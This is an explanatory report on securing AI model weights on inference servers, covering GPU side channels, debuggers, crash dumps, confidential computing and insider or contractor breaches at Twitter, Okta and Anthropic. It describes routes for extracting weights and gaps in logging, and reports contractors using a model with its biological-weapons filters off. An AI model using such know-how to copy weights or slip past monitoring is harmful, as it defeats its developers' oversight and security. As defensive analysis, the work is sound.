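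However, a GPU's power use and temperature depend on what it is computing, so they can act as a *side channel*, a by-product of computing that reveals information. *Energon* (2025) studies GPUs running transformers, the design behind large language models. It reports that a model's encoder and decoder layers could be accurately inferred from a single recording. The researchers disclosed the problem to NVIDIA. Fleet monitoring probably gives much less detail. A GPU runs through all of a model's layers in a fraction of a second, so a reading every few seconds reveals little about any one of them.

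### Profilers and performance counters

A *profiler* measures where a program spends its time. Engineers use one when a service is slow and they can't tell why from telemetry. The profiler records when each GPU routine, or *kernel*, starts and finishes, usually with its name. It can also read *performance counters*, registers in the chip that count events such as memory reads. The names and order of the kernels suggest what kinds of layers the model has, and the timings suggest how large they are.

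Jain and colleagues note that earlier researchers often inferred architectures from kernel launches or patterns of memory use. They add that current serving software makes this harder because it records a sequence of kernels once and then replays it, hiding the launches of individual layers.

Ordinary users could once read GPU performance counters. According to NVIDIA's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, the company restricted access in response to the 2018 paper *Rendered Insecure*, which argued that side-channel attacks on GPUs were practical. By default, later drivers let only administrators use the counters. Administrators can accept the security risk and open them to everyone, according to NVIDIA's *Manage GPU Performance Counters*.

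The restriction mainly stops one user of a shared GPU from spying on another. *MoEcho* (2025) gives an example of such spying, using a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K3. It used a performance counter on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU to work out how much work each expert was doing. It also identified the order in which the experts ran, with an error rate of 3.4%, by watching a small cache that programs on the GPU share. Different text goes to different experts, so these measurements can reveal something about users' prompts, but they do not reveal the weights.

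*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an older attack called Leaky DNN. When two programs take turns on a GPU, one can use the delays at each switch to infer the types and order of layers in the other's model. Jain and colleagues observe that very large models typically have whole servers to themselves, so a company running one is an unlikely victim.

Limiting the counters to administrators does little to restrict operators, who are usually administrators already. It may even lead a company to grant too much access, because an engineer who only wants to time a few kernels has to ask for root access, which allows them to read everything.

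NVIDIA drivers from version R610 onward offer narrower permissions. An administrator can allow a particular engineer to profile a program, profile the whole GPU or record hardware traces, all without root access. The administrator can't limit a permission to one GPU, so it applies to every GPU the engineer can already use. An older setting that opens profiling to all users overrides the new permissions, so a company that adopts them needs to check that the old setting is off.

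### Debuggers

A *debugger* stops a program and lets an engineer look inside it. NVIDIA's product page for its GPU debugger, *CUDA-GDB*, says that users can read and write memory and registers while the program is suspended. On an inference host, that memory contains the weights, so anyone allowed to debug the serving program can in effect read them. Someone who can write to memory could also change how the model behaves without altering any file on disk.

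On Linux, users can normally debug their own programs, and root can debug anyone's. The serving program usually runs under its own account, so an engineer who can log in to that account may be able to attach a debugger without root access.

If someone used a debugger to steal a terabyte of weights from a busy host, somebody would probably notice, because the model stops answering while the program is suspended. A long session would look normal on a hung host, which is where engineers are most likely to want a debugger. That host has already stopped answering, and the service has probably sent its traffic elsewhere.

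In many hangs, the engineer mainly needs the *call stack*, a list of the functions the program was in the middle of running. According to NVIDIA, release 13.3 of the debugger can also show the stack on the main processor at the point where it launched a GPU kernel. A call stack is about a page of text, which may reveal function names and some of the architecture, but not the weights. A company could let engineers collect call stacks through a tool that does nothing else, and keep the full debugger for rarer cases.

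### Crash dumps and support bundles

A *crash dump*, or core dump, is a file recording what was in memory when a program or machine failed. It lets engineers restart the service immediately and investigate afterward. It can expose the same information as a debugger, with the added problem that people can copy the file, attach it to a bug report and forget about it.

NVIDIA's GPU dump tool saves everything by default, including the GPU's memory. vLLM's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025) warns that this is impractical for large models, which fill almost all of the GPU memory and would produce dumps of hundreds of gigabytes. It recommends settings that leave the memory out to save space, which also keeps the weights out of the file. With the default settings, dumps from all eight GPUs of a server running Kimi K2 would contain the whole terabyte of weights, along with parts of any conversations in progress.

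A model may not take long to reconstruct from a copy of memory, even though the copy isn't organized into model files. Jain and colleagues tested this with raw copies of memory from NVIDIA L40S GPUs, assuming that the attacker knew the architecture and had at least one correct answer to check the result against. They reconstructed models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours. When they scattered the weights across physical memory, as their defense does, they could not reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time.

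Those copies came from outside the serving program. A crash dump should be easier to interpret, because it normally preserves the program's own map of its memory, which lets a debugger read the dump. The program needs an orderly view of the weights to use them, even if they are scattered in the hardware, so scattering would presumably do little to protect the weights in a dump.

Even a dump without GPU memory can expose the weights. The server's main memory may still hold some of the weights from when the program loaded them, or it may hold the key that decrypts the stored files. Anyone who found that key, which may be only 32 bytes long, and had a copy of the encrypted files could read the weights.

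A *support bundle* is an archive of diagnostic files that a customer sends to a manufacturer when reporting a fault. It typically contains logs, settings, software versions and hardware errors, none of which should include weights. But a script usually assembles the bundle, and if it collects everything in a certain folder, it will include any dump that somebody left there. Logs can contain passwords, the names of internal servers or users' prompts. Once the bundle is sent, the AI company has little control over who opens it or how long the manufacturer keeps it.

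### The stolen Microsoft key

People often cite a theft from Microsoft as an example of a secret leaking through a crash dump, though nobody has established that it happened that way. In May and June 2023, hackers broke into email accounts at 22 organizations. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and believes it operates from China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, reports that the hackers reached the accounts of over 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

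The hackers had obtained a *signing key*, a secret that Microsoft used to certify that users had logged in, and could use it to forge that certification. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for business and government email too.

In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) offered an explanation:

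1. The system that used the key crashed in April 2021 and produced a dump.
2. Software should have removed the key from the dump, but a timing bug left it there.
3. Microsoft's systems did not detect the key, and staff moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet.
4. A scan for passwords and keys missed it there as well.
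5. The hackers took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft called this the most probable mechanism. It had no logs showing the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that it had realized soon after publication that the article was inaccurate. It had never found a dump containing the key. It corrected the article on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the board. In its report, dated March 20, the board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key while the company was creating it.

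In its correction, Microsoft still thought it most likely that operational errors had let key material leave the secure environment, and that the hackers had found it in the debugging environment through the engineer's account. But it now said that the timing bug had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft had also described moving dumps out as consistent with its standard process, but it meant only that no rule prohibited this at the time, as one does now.

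The case is therefore weak evidence that crash dumps leak secrets, but good evidence that a company may be unable to find out later whether one did. The comparison is also imperfect, because a signing key is small enough to go unnoticed in almost any file and a terabyte of weights is not. The key that decrypts the weights is much more like the one Microsoft lost. But Microsoft was able to invalidate its stolen key, on June 24, 2023, whereas an AI company that replaces a decryption key does not protect weights that somebody has already decrypted.

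### The management controller

Technicians can use the management controller to view a server's screen remotely and switch its power on or off. They can also use it to update firmware and see each GPU's temperature and performance counters, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The white paper warns that the effects could be catastrophic if the wrong person gained this access.

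None of these functions gives direct access to the weights, though restarting from another disk image may expose the drives. The counters might reveal some of the model's architecture. Recent NVIDIA GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, which makes firmware updates less worrying than they would be if a technician could install any code on a GPU.

The controller often has its own accounts, so a company that records every Linux login on its hosts could easily miss someone using the controller unless it also collects the controller's logs.

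### What confidential-computing mode turns off

Without confidential computing, the hypervisor can read everything in a virtual machine's main memory and GPU memory, as an article in ACM Queue explains. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode blocks this, and it also restricts several diagnostic tools that might let information out another way:

- The management controller sees only anonymous information about the health of the GPU card.
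- The hardware disables all performance counters.
- JTAG, an electrical connection for debugging chips, stops working on the GPU.
- Developer tools such as Nsight Systems, one of NVIDIA's profilers, no longer work, according to an operations guide from NVIDIA (2025).

According to the same guide, a standard function for timing GPU work becomes inaccurate. An engineer investigating a slow host therefore loses several of the tools designed for that job.

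NVIDIA offers a partial way around this, a development mode called CC DevTools that keeps encryption on but lets the performance counters work again. It is not entirely clear how much this helps, because NVIDIA's *Known Issues* page for its profiling software says that profiling doesn't work in any confidential-computing mode.

A company would want to know if a host with real weights was running in DevTools mode. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), a GPU in this mode fails *attestation*, a check in which the hardware sends a signed report of what it is running. The notes also list as a known issue that the GPU is marked ready for work automatically in DevTools mode, whereas in full confidential mode it accepts no work until a person or program marks it ready. The failed check therefore protects the weights only if another system acts on it, such as a key service that withholds the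 host's decryption key.

These restrictions apply mostly to people outside the protected virtual machine, such as the cloud provider's staff. An engineer with root access inside it can still read the serving program's main memory. A dump that the program writes will also be readable unless it is encrypted before it leaves the virtual machine.

### Parts sent out for repair

Whether a failed part can carry weights out of the building depends mainly on whether it keeps data without power. GPU memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a GPU that spends a day in a delivery van should hold no weights in memory when it arrives. In confidential-computing mode, NVIDIA also requires a reset that scrubs the GPU before a new protected session can begin. *Kraken* (2026), for example, studies ways to recover weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, but the GPU must be running.

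Drives are a bigger concern because one of the 3.84 TB drives in a DGX B300 could hold three copies of a one-terabyte model. If the server spreads its files evenly across all eight drives, each would hold about an eighth of the model, or 125 GB. Built-in encryption protects the data if the owner has set the drives to lock when they lose power. Erasing a drive before sending it away is less dependable, because a broken drive may not respond to the erase command.

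The simplest solution is to destroy failed drives on site. Manufacturers may want a faulty part back in exchange for a free replacement, but many sell a support option that lets customers keep their drives. A company that returns a whole server has to remove the drives first. It should also clear the management controller, whose permanent storage may hold passwords and network settings.

Replacement parts carry a different risk, since someone could have tampered with them in transit. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that recent NVIDIA GPUs have a key built permanently into the chip, and the owner can use it to confirm that the GPU is genuine and running authentic firmware.

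### Diagnosing faults without copying memory

Telemetry is the obvious starting point because every on-call engineer can use it without logging in to a host. When engineers can't explain a fault from telemetry, the company can try to collect more evidence without capturing the contents of memory.

Crash dumps are fairly easy to limit. A company can turn them off, or record only the call stack, the error and a few other useful details. To redact a dump, software can either search it for known secrets and remove them, or save only items on an approved list. An approved list is safer because it leaves out secrets that nobody thought to search for. Weights would be especially hard to search for, since they are just a very long series of numbers.

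If engineers need a full dump, the host can encrypt it with a key that the on-call team doesn't have. A few people could then open it on an isolated machine inside the production network and delete it after a fixed period. The company should keep the access logs longer than the dump, or, like Microsoft, it may be unable to tell who opened it.

Engineers can also try to reproduce the fault on a host with *dummy weights*, which are random numbers loaded into a model with the same layers. GPUs take about the same time and memory to multiply random numbers as trained ones, so many crashes, memory shortages and communication failures should still occur. Engineers can then use a debugger, save full dumps or bring in the manufacturer's specialist without exposing the real weights.

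But some faults depend on the actual values of the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the trained weights help decide which experts handle each piece of text. Random weights will distribute the work differently, so a problem caused by one overloaded expert might disappear. Wrong answers are also hard to recognize when the model produces only nonsense, so the engineer would have to compare its calculations with those of another processor. An openly released model of a similar design can be a better test in both cases. Unlike random weights, it also hides the company's architecture from an outside specialist.

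These test hosts cost money because a company needs spare machines of each type it uses, and the GPUs it sets aside for testing can't serve customers. Somebody also has to prepare a new dummy model whenever the architecture changes. If this work isn't done before a fault occurs, engineers will probably debug the live host instead.

Suppose a host hangs at three in the morning for the third time in a week, and telemetry shows nothing unusual. Within a few minutes, the on-call engineer can save the call stacks and a dump without memory, then restart the serving program. The next day, colleagues can try to reproduce the hang with dummy weights. If they can't, they may have to attach a debugger to a host with the real weights, but they can do this during working hours with a second engineer watching.

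## What did the abuse of Twitter's internal tools show?

Having a second engineer watch a debugging session only makes sense if trusted people sometimes misuse their access or outsiders sometimes take it over. Twitter (now X) has had well-documented cases of both. In 2014 and 2015, according to US prosecutors, Saudi Arabia recruited two employees to look up its critics. In 2017, a departing worker switched off President Trump's account. In 2020, a group led by a 17-year-old tricked staff over the phone and took over dozens of famous accounts.

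### What the tools could do

Twitter built internal tools to help its support staff deal with reports of abuse and assist people who had lost control of their accounts. One tool, Profile Viewer, displayed users' private details. These could include an email address, a phone number and an IP address, which often indicates roughly where someone is connecting from. Other tools could change an account's settings and so give someone else control of it.

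More than a thousand employees and contractors could use the tools for changing user accounts in early 2020, according to two former employees quoted in Inquirer Technology's *More than 1,000 people at Twitter had ability to aid hack* (2020). Some worked for outside firms such as Cognizant. Twitter declined to comment on the figure, but said in *An update on our security incident* (2020) that it strictly limited access and granted it only for valid business reasons. Both claims could be true, since a worldwide support operation may well have a thousand people with a valid reason for access.

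### The Saudi lookups

FBI agent Letitia Wu's *Criminal Complaint* (2019) set out the evidence for arresting the two employees and a go-between. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media organizations in the Middle East and North Africa. His contact with the Saudis began with ordinary business in 2014, when a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked him to help verify a news personality's account. He then arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi visitors, including an official who worked for a member of the royal family. The official met Abouammo again in London that December and gave him a luxury watch.

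Within a week, Abouammo looked up the email address of a prominent critic of the Saudi government who had more than a million followers. He viewed the critic's details on six more days before the end of February 2015. Wu traced three payments of $100,000 from the official, two of them made after Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015.

The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, was a site-reliability engineer, like the on-call engineers who look after inference hosts. A Saudi marketing businessman contacted him in February 2015. In May, Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than twelve hours to meet the official's circle. A week later he began looking up users, and by November he had viewed the private data of more than 6,000. On June 14 alone, he viewed about 5,502 accounts in less than twelve hours, or one every 7.6 seconds on average. Wu suggests he may have used bulk searches. He kept looking up users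 in July and August while on leave in Saudi Arabia.

The events of June 6 are especially hard to explain innocently. Alzabarah looked up four accounts in half an hour, and less than five hours later the official saved a note about the same four people. Saudi police had officially asked Twitter for data on two of them. But the note included the time when one of those two logged in after Twitter had already answered the request about that person, so the official must have had another source.

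Neither man's job required access to users' private information. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access to Profile Viewer, a permission left over from earlier rules. When Twitter confronted him on December 2, 2015, he admitted to the lookups but said he had done them out of curiosity. The company took his laptop and escorted him out. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next morning and resigned by email from the plane.

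Alzabarah had left almost four years before prosecutors filed the complaint, and an affidavit gives only their side. Abouammo did stand trial. A jury convicted him in 2022 of fraud, obstruction and acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and he received 42 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but ordered the trial judge to reconsider the sentence.

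He left prison in June 2025. On June 11, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his obstruction conviction, which concerned an invoice he had faked to show the FBI. He had faked it at home in Seattle, but prosecutors tried him in San Francisco. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

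### Eleven minutes without President Trump

On November 2, 2017, Donald Trump's Twitter account went offline for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error, then said that a customer-support employee had deactivated the account on their last day, according to Fortune's *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day at Work* (2017).

Later that month, a young German named Bahtiyar Duysak came forward. He said he had been a contractor in the department that reviews reports of abusive behavior, though Twitter declined to confirm his identity (WHYY, *Man who deactivated Trump’s Twitter account*). He said that a report about Trump arrived near the end of his final shift, and that he started the deactivation without expecting it to go through (Engadget, 2017). He told TechCrunch that it was a "mistake" and "just random" (quoted in DW, *German behind short-lived closure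 of @realDonaldTrump*, 2017).

Duysak had an obvious reason to call this an accident, but nobody seems to have paid him or planned it with him. Twitter quickly restored the account. It also cut the number of people who could change national leaders' accounts. Reuters suggested in 2020 that this cut may be why that year's hackers took over Joe Biden's account but not Trump's.

### The callers of July 2020

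New York's Department of Financial Services investigated the 2020 attack because the hackers had impersonated cryptocurrency companies that it regulated. Several summaries of its findings agree on how the hackers got in:

1. They phoned Twitter employees and claimed to be from the company's IT staff, calling about problems with the VPN (the secure connection for remote work). CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures* explains that many employees were working from home during the pandemic.
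2. They sent the employees to a fake login page, which captured their passwords.
3. Twitter's login system also required a second confirmation. Some employees approved it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack*.
4. Not all of these employees could use the account tools. The hackers used the logins they had to learn how Twitter worked internally, then targeted people with more access.

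The hackers used those employees' logins to reset passwords and post a bitcoin scam from accounts including those of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Barack Obama. By Twitter's count, they targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven. The scam took in more than $118,000 in bitcoin, according to TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure*. The hackers also sold access to some accounts.

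The attack lasted about a day and could have done much more damage. The attackers were able to post as a presidential candidate in an election year, but they used that access for a fairly crude fraud. Jack Dorsey, then the chief executive, told investors that Twitter had fallen behind in protecting employees from this kind of trick and in restricting its internal tools.

Graham Ivan Clark, the 17-year-old who led the group, was sentenced to three years, according to Hackread's *Jail Time*. Joseph O'Connor, a British man who had agreed to pay $10,000 for access to one account, was sentenced to five years in June 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses* shows that his sentence also covered a cryptocurrency theft of about $794,000, stalking and other crimes. It is therefore a poor guide to how courts punish the misuse of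 internal tools.

### Peiter Zatko's allegations

In 2022, Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, told the US Senate that the problem went well beyond support tools. He alleged that every engineer at Twitter could reach the *production environment*, the live systems and data behind the service. That would be about half of some 7,000 employees, according to KTVZ's *Twitter is unable to catch and remove foreign agents in its ranks*. IAPP's *Twitter whistleblower testifies before US Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that he also said Twitter kept too few logs to see what a suspected foreign agent had accessed. Twitter had earlier called his claims "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies", according to S&P Global.

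Zatko knew Twitter's security from the inside, but he was in open conflict with the company, so his figures remain allegations. In the Saudi case, Wu could list some of Alzabarah's lookups to the minute. That is consistent with Zatko's complaint about logs if Twitter recorded the use of its support tools better than what engineers did elsewhere in production. A tool with a few fixed functions is easier to log usefully than a shell.

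### Which controls would have helped?

The Saudi case involved bribed insiders, although money may not have been the only motive. In his private notes, Alzabarah complained about getting no credit and wished for a permanent position that would secure his family's future. Duysak said he acted on impulse. The employees who answered the phone in 2020 were deceived and probably thought they were helping their own IT department.

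| Control | Bribed insiders, 2014–15 | Impulsive insider, 2017 | Deceived insiders, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Yes, since neither man needed it | Only if someone else handled leaders' accounts | Partly, with fewer people to trick |
| Approval by a second person | Too slow for every lookup, but workable for bulk searches | Very likely | Probably, for changes to prominent accounts |
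| Phishing-resistant keys | No | No | Yes, against the fake login page |
| Alerts on lookups without a support ticket | Yes, in most instances | No, since he was answering a report | Yes, but perhaps only after the first takeovers |

Reducing the number of people with access is the obvious answer to the Saudi case. It does less against callers, who need to fool only one or two people. Suppose that each call has a 1% chance of success and that the callers try everyone who has access:

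chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99<sup>number of people</sup>

With 1,000 people, success is almost certain. With 60, the size of the imaginary on-call staff described earlier, the chance is still 45%. If only the ten engineers on duty have access, it falls to about 10%. The 1% figure is invented, and in reality somebody would probably raise the alarm after a few strange calls, but the example shows why a company needs other controls as well.

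A *phishing-resistant key* is usually a small physical device that an employee plugs in or taps to log in. It checks the website's address before it responds, so a fake site at another address can't get a login that works on the real one, even if the employee is fooled. But a key can't stop a caller from persuading an employee to log in to the real site and make the change the caller wants, or from persuading a help desk to replace a "lost" key.

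A second approver could have stopped such a change. John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, suggested requiring two people to change key settings on any account with more than 10,000 followers. Staff could still have handled the great majority of routine requests without approval.

Alerts need more careful design than the table suggests. A limit on the number of lookups would have caught Alzabarah on June 14, but not Abouammo, who viewed very few accounts. To catch him, a company would have to compare each lookup with a support ticket. On February 3, 2015, the Saudi official filed a complaint with Twitter accusing a second critic of impersonation, and Abouammo looked up that user's email address four days later. An alert that checked only whether a ticket existed might have missed this lookup, because the ticket was genuine, though not one that a partnerships manager would normally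 handle. The alert would also have to check who was assigned to the ticket.

Somebody also has to respond to the alerts. The former employees told Reuters that Twitter had improved its logging after the Saudi case, yet the 2020 hackers still took control of 45 accounts.

### How far does the comparison hold?

The Twitter tools were built to show private data and change accounts, so everyone who misused them was using them more or less as designed. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a support tool that displays a customer's account or conversations. Permission to use such a tool needn't include access to an inference host, so the figure of a thousand people doesn't indicate how many can reach model weights. The access that Zatko described is a closer match because it concerned engineers and live systems, but the evidence for it is the weakest in the Twitter record.

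Model weights are also much larger than the data Alzabarah viewed. If each of the 5,502 records he viewed on June 14 took up 10 kilobytes, a generous guess for an email address and some login history, he saw 55 megabytes that day. A terabyte of weights is about 18,000 times as much.

This makes an impulsive theft of weights unlikely. A thief would need to prepare, including by arranging somewhere to store a terabyte of data. Someone in Duysak's position could shut down a model or delete files on a whim, but the company could restore them from another copy.

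The bribery in the Twitter case is much more relevant to AI servers. Saudi Arabia recruited Alzabarah through a phone call, a dinner and a short trip, none of which depended on the kind of system he worked on. A government that would pay $300,000 mostly for a few critics' contact details might pay far more for the weights of a leading model. An engineer who maintains inference hosts would also have a better excuse for logging in than Alzabarah did, because it is part of the job. Matching logins to repair tickets is still worthwhile, but a thief can wait for a real fault and log in under that ticket.

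The deception used against Twitter's employees could also work on the staff who operate AI servers. On-call engineers expect urgent messages from colleagues they may never have met, especially when shifts pass between countries. A caller who tricked one of them would get whatever access that engineer's login allowed, which could be root access to many hosts. The 2020 hackers began with employees who could not use the account tools, so training only the people with powerful access would miss some of the people a caller might try first.

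Twitter's response to the 2020 attack shows that cutting access in a hurry can slow routine work. The company sharply limited the use of its internal tools during the investigation and warned that it would be slower to help people with their accounts, review reported tweets and process applications from developers. An AI company that suddenly shut its operators out could rely on automatic restarts for most failures, but hosts with unusual faults would stay broken until operators regained access.

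## What happens when support staff work for a contractor?

Many of the people who look after servers work for outside firms, as did some of the people who could use Twitter's account tools. An outside firm usually hires and vets its own staff, and often supplies their laptops. If somebody breaks into the firm's systems, the firm may know weeks before its client does. Okta, a US company that handles logins for other businesses, has published detailed accounts of two break-ins to its customer support, one through a contractor and one probably through an employee's personal account. Anthropic also had an incident involving a contractor in 2026.

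### How Lapsus$ reached Okta

Businesses use Okta so that their employees can log in once and reach email, files and other systems. Okta had more than 18,000 customers, according to Krebs on Security (2023), so a person with enough control over Okta could get into many other companies' systems.

In January 2022, some of Okta's support engineers worked for Sitel, an outsourcing firm that had bought Okta's contractor Sykes a few months earlier. The hackers who attacked Okta that month belonged to Lapsus$, a loose group that stole data and demanded money for it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), the group had eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. The board describes a three-stage attack in which the hackers went through the contractor to reach the service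 provider, and through the provider to reach its customers.

Okta (2022) gave this timeline, in UTC:

1. **January 16–21.** An intruder had access to Sitel's systems.
2. **January 20, 23:18.** Okta's security team received an alert that someone in a new location had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The login failed because the engineer did not accept a second confirmation request.
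3. **January 21, 00:28.** Okta ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account, 70 minutes after the alert.
4. **January 21, 18:00.** Okta sent its evidence to Sitel, which had hired a forensic firm.
5. **March 17.** Sitel sent Okta a summary of the firm's report, which was dated March 10.
6. **March 22, 03:30.** Lapsus$ posted screenshots online. Okta connected them with the January incident within 90 minutes, and received the full report about nine hours after the screenshots appeared.

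Okta had blocked the new login, but the intruder was also using remote desktop software to control the engineer's laptop, which was already logged in. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a computer left open in a coffee shop. A phishing-resistant key would not have helped much, since it protects the login and the engineer had already logged in.

Sitel owned and managed the laptop, so Okta depended on Sitel to learn what had happened on it. A leaked forensic report gives some idea of Sitel's security. According to IT Pro's *Leaked report on Okta breach reveals finer details of LAPSUS$ operation*, the intruder disabled the security software, then downloaded and ran a well-known password-stealing tool from a public website. iTnews' *Lapsus$ hackers exploited Okta supplier's security lapses* adds that the intruder found a spreadsheet called "DomAdmins-LastPass.xlsx". The name suggests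 that someone had exported administrators' passwords from a password manager.

### What the support tool could do

Sitel's engineers did most of their work in an Okta program called SuperUser. Despite its name, the program gave them fairly limited powers over a customer's *tenant*, the customer's own area within Okta's service. The limits below come from Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022).

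| Action | Could a support engineer do it? |
|---|---|
| See a list of a customer's users | Yes |
| Trigger a password reset | Yes, but not choose or see the new password |
| Reset a user's second login factor | Yes |
| Act as a user of the customer's system ("impersonation") | Only if the customer's administrator allowed it |
| Create or delete users | No |
| Download a customer's database | No |

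Okta argued that an intruder who triggered a password reset would still need the user's email account to use it. This is a good defense against someone who doesn't have the user's password, but a weaker one against someone who has already bought or stolen it, because resetting the second factor might remove the only remaining obstacle.

The engineers also had other tools, including the chat program Slack. Lapsus$ claimed that the engineers could join any of 8,600 channels and that people had posted keys to Amazon's cloud service in some of them, according to IT Pro's *Okta reveals full extent of LAPSUS$ breach as hackers announce hiatus*. The group liked to boast, so its claim is weak evidence. But a company that carefully limits its support tool can lose some of that protection by giving the same people an open chat system.

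### From 366 customers to two

When the screenshots appeared, Okta could not tell which actions were the intruder's. It went through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose tenant anyone at Sitel had opened in the five days. The total was 366, about 2.5% of Okta's customers, including those whose tenants Sitel staff had opened only for ordinary support work.

In April, after a second forensic firm had investigated, Okta (2022) reported that the intruder had controlled one workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on January 21 and had opened two customers' tenants, but had failed to reset any passwords, change any settings or impersonate anyone. Lapsus$ had predicted that an outside investigation would reach results very different from Okta's. Okta hired the investigators, so some caution is warranted, but it also gave their report to the customers on its original list,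 many of whom presumably had security staff able to question it.

The narrow tool and the short session probably both limited the damage. Twenty-five minutes of access to an inference host could be more serious. A terabyte can be copied in that time at about 5.3 gigabits a second, which is well within the range of a data-center server.

Okta started notifying customers 60 days after it had suspended the account, and it admitted that waiting so long was an error. In January it had known only about a failed login and an investigation at Sitel, and it had not pressed Sitel for more information. It also thought it should have acted faster on the summary, although the summary did not contain the screenshots. Okta had cut off Sitel's access by March 26, and it also ended the contract. It decided to manage every device that outside firms use to reach its support tools, and to show support engineers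 less information.

### Okta's second breach

The next break-in lasted from September 28 to October 17, 2023. David Bradbury, then Okta's chief security officer, explains how it happened in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023).

Customers with a problem often sent Okta a *HAR file*, a recording of the traffic between their browser and a website. It can include a *session token*, a string of characters that the site gives the browser after login to keep the user logged in from one click to the next. Anyone who copies a valid token can act as that user without a password. The intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers and used tokens from them to take over sessions at five.

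The intruder got in through a *service account*, an account meant for a program instead of a person. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Bradbury thought someone had most likely broken into the employee's Google account or a personal device. Okta managed the laptop and employed its user, so neither of the main changes it had made after the Sitel case would have prevented the breach. Okta has since blocked personal Google profiles in the browser on its laptops.

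Customers noticed the problem before Okta did. 1Password, which makes password-management software, reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach*, 1Password was assured that Okta was not the source, and then focused on the employee who had uploaded the file. On October 2, the security company BeyondTrust also reported an attack, and it later gave Okta an internet address that the intruder had used. Okta used that address to find the service account on October 16 and disabled the account the next day, 18 days after 1Password's report.

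Okta had been looking at the wrong log entries. The system recorded one kind of event when someone opened a file from inside a support case and another when they opened it from a general "Files" tab. The intruder used the tab, but Okta's investigators were checking the events recorded for cases, so they missed the downloads for 14 days. An AI company could make the same mistake if it logged every time an operator opened the weights through the usual program but not when someone copied the files with an ordinary Linux command.

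Bradbury (2023) stressed in Okta's first public notice, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, that the support system was separate from the production service, which the breach had not affected. The systems were separate, but the support system contained tokens that worked in production, so the separation did not protect the five customers. A support bundle sent to a GPU manufacturer carries the same risk, so the sender should remove any passwords or keys first, or cancel them as soon as the file is sent.

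In late November, Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) disclosed that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system, except customers in certain government environments. Okta's investigators had recreated the intruder's report with its usual filters on. They later noticed that the real download was much larger than their copy and realized the intruder had switched the filters off. According to Okta, an outside forensic firm then found no further malicious activity.

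In 2022, Okta based its first estimate of affected customers on everything that staff at its support contractor, Sitel, had touched, so the estimate later fell. The 2023 estimate rose because Okta had counted only what its investigators had found so far. For model weights, it seems safer to start with every host that the contractor's staff could reach, and to remove a host only after confirming from the logs that nobody copied anything from it.

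### Contractors and Anthropic's models

AI companies also hire outside firms to produce training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites Anthropic's statement that it trained its Claude 4 models partly on data from labeling services and paid contractors. These workers typically talk with a model or rate its answers. A company has to decide how far to trust them, much as it does with contractors who repair its servers.

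Anthropic described a breach by contractors in its Risk Report of August 14, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The flaw was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, Mythos Preview was reachable without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

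ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) places the flaw in a data-collection platform and adds that the contractors went through the vendor's environment, not Anthropic's production API. Both accounts rely on Anthropic's own description of the incident.

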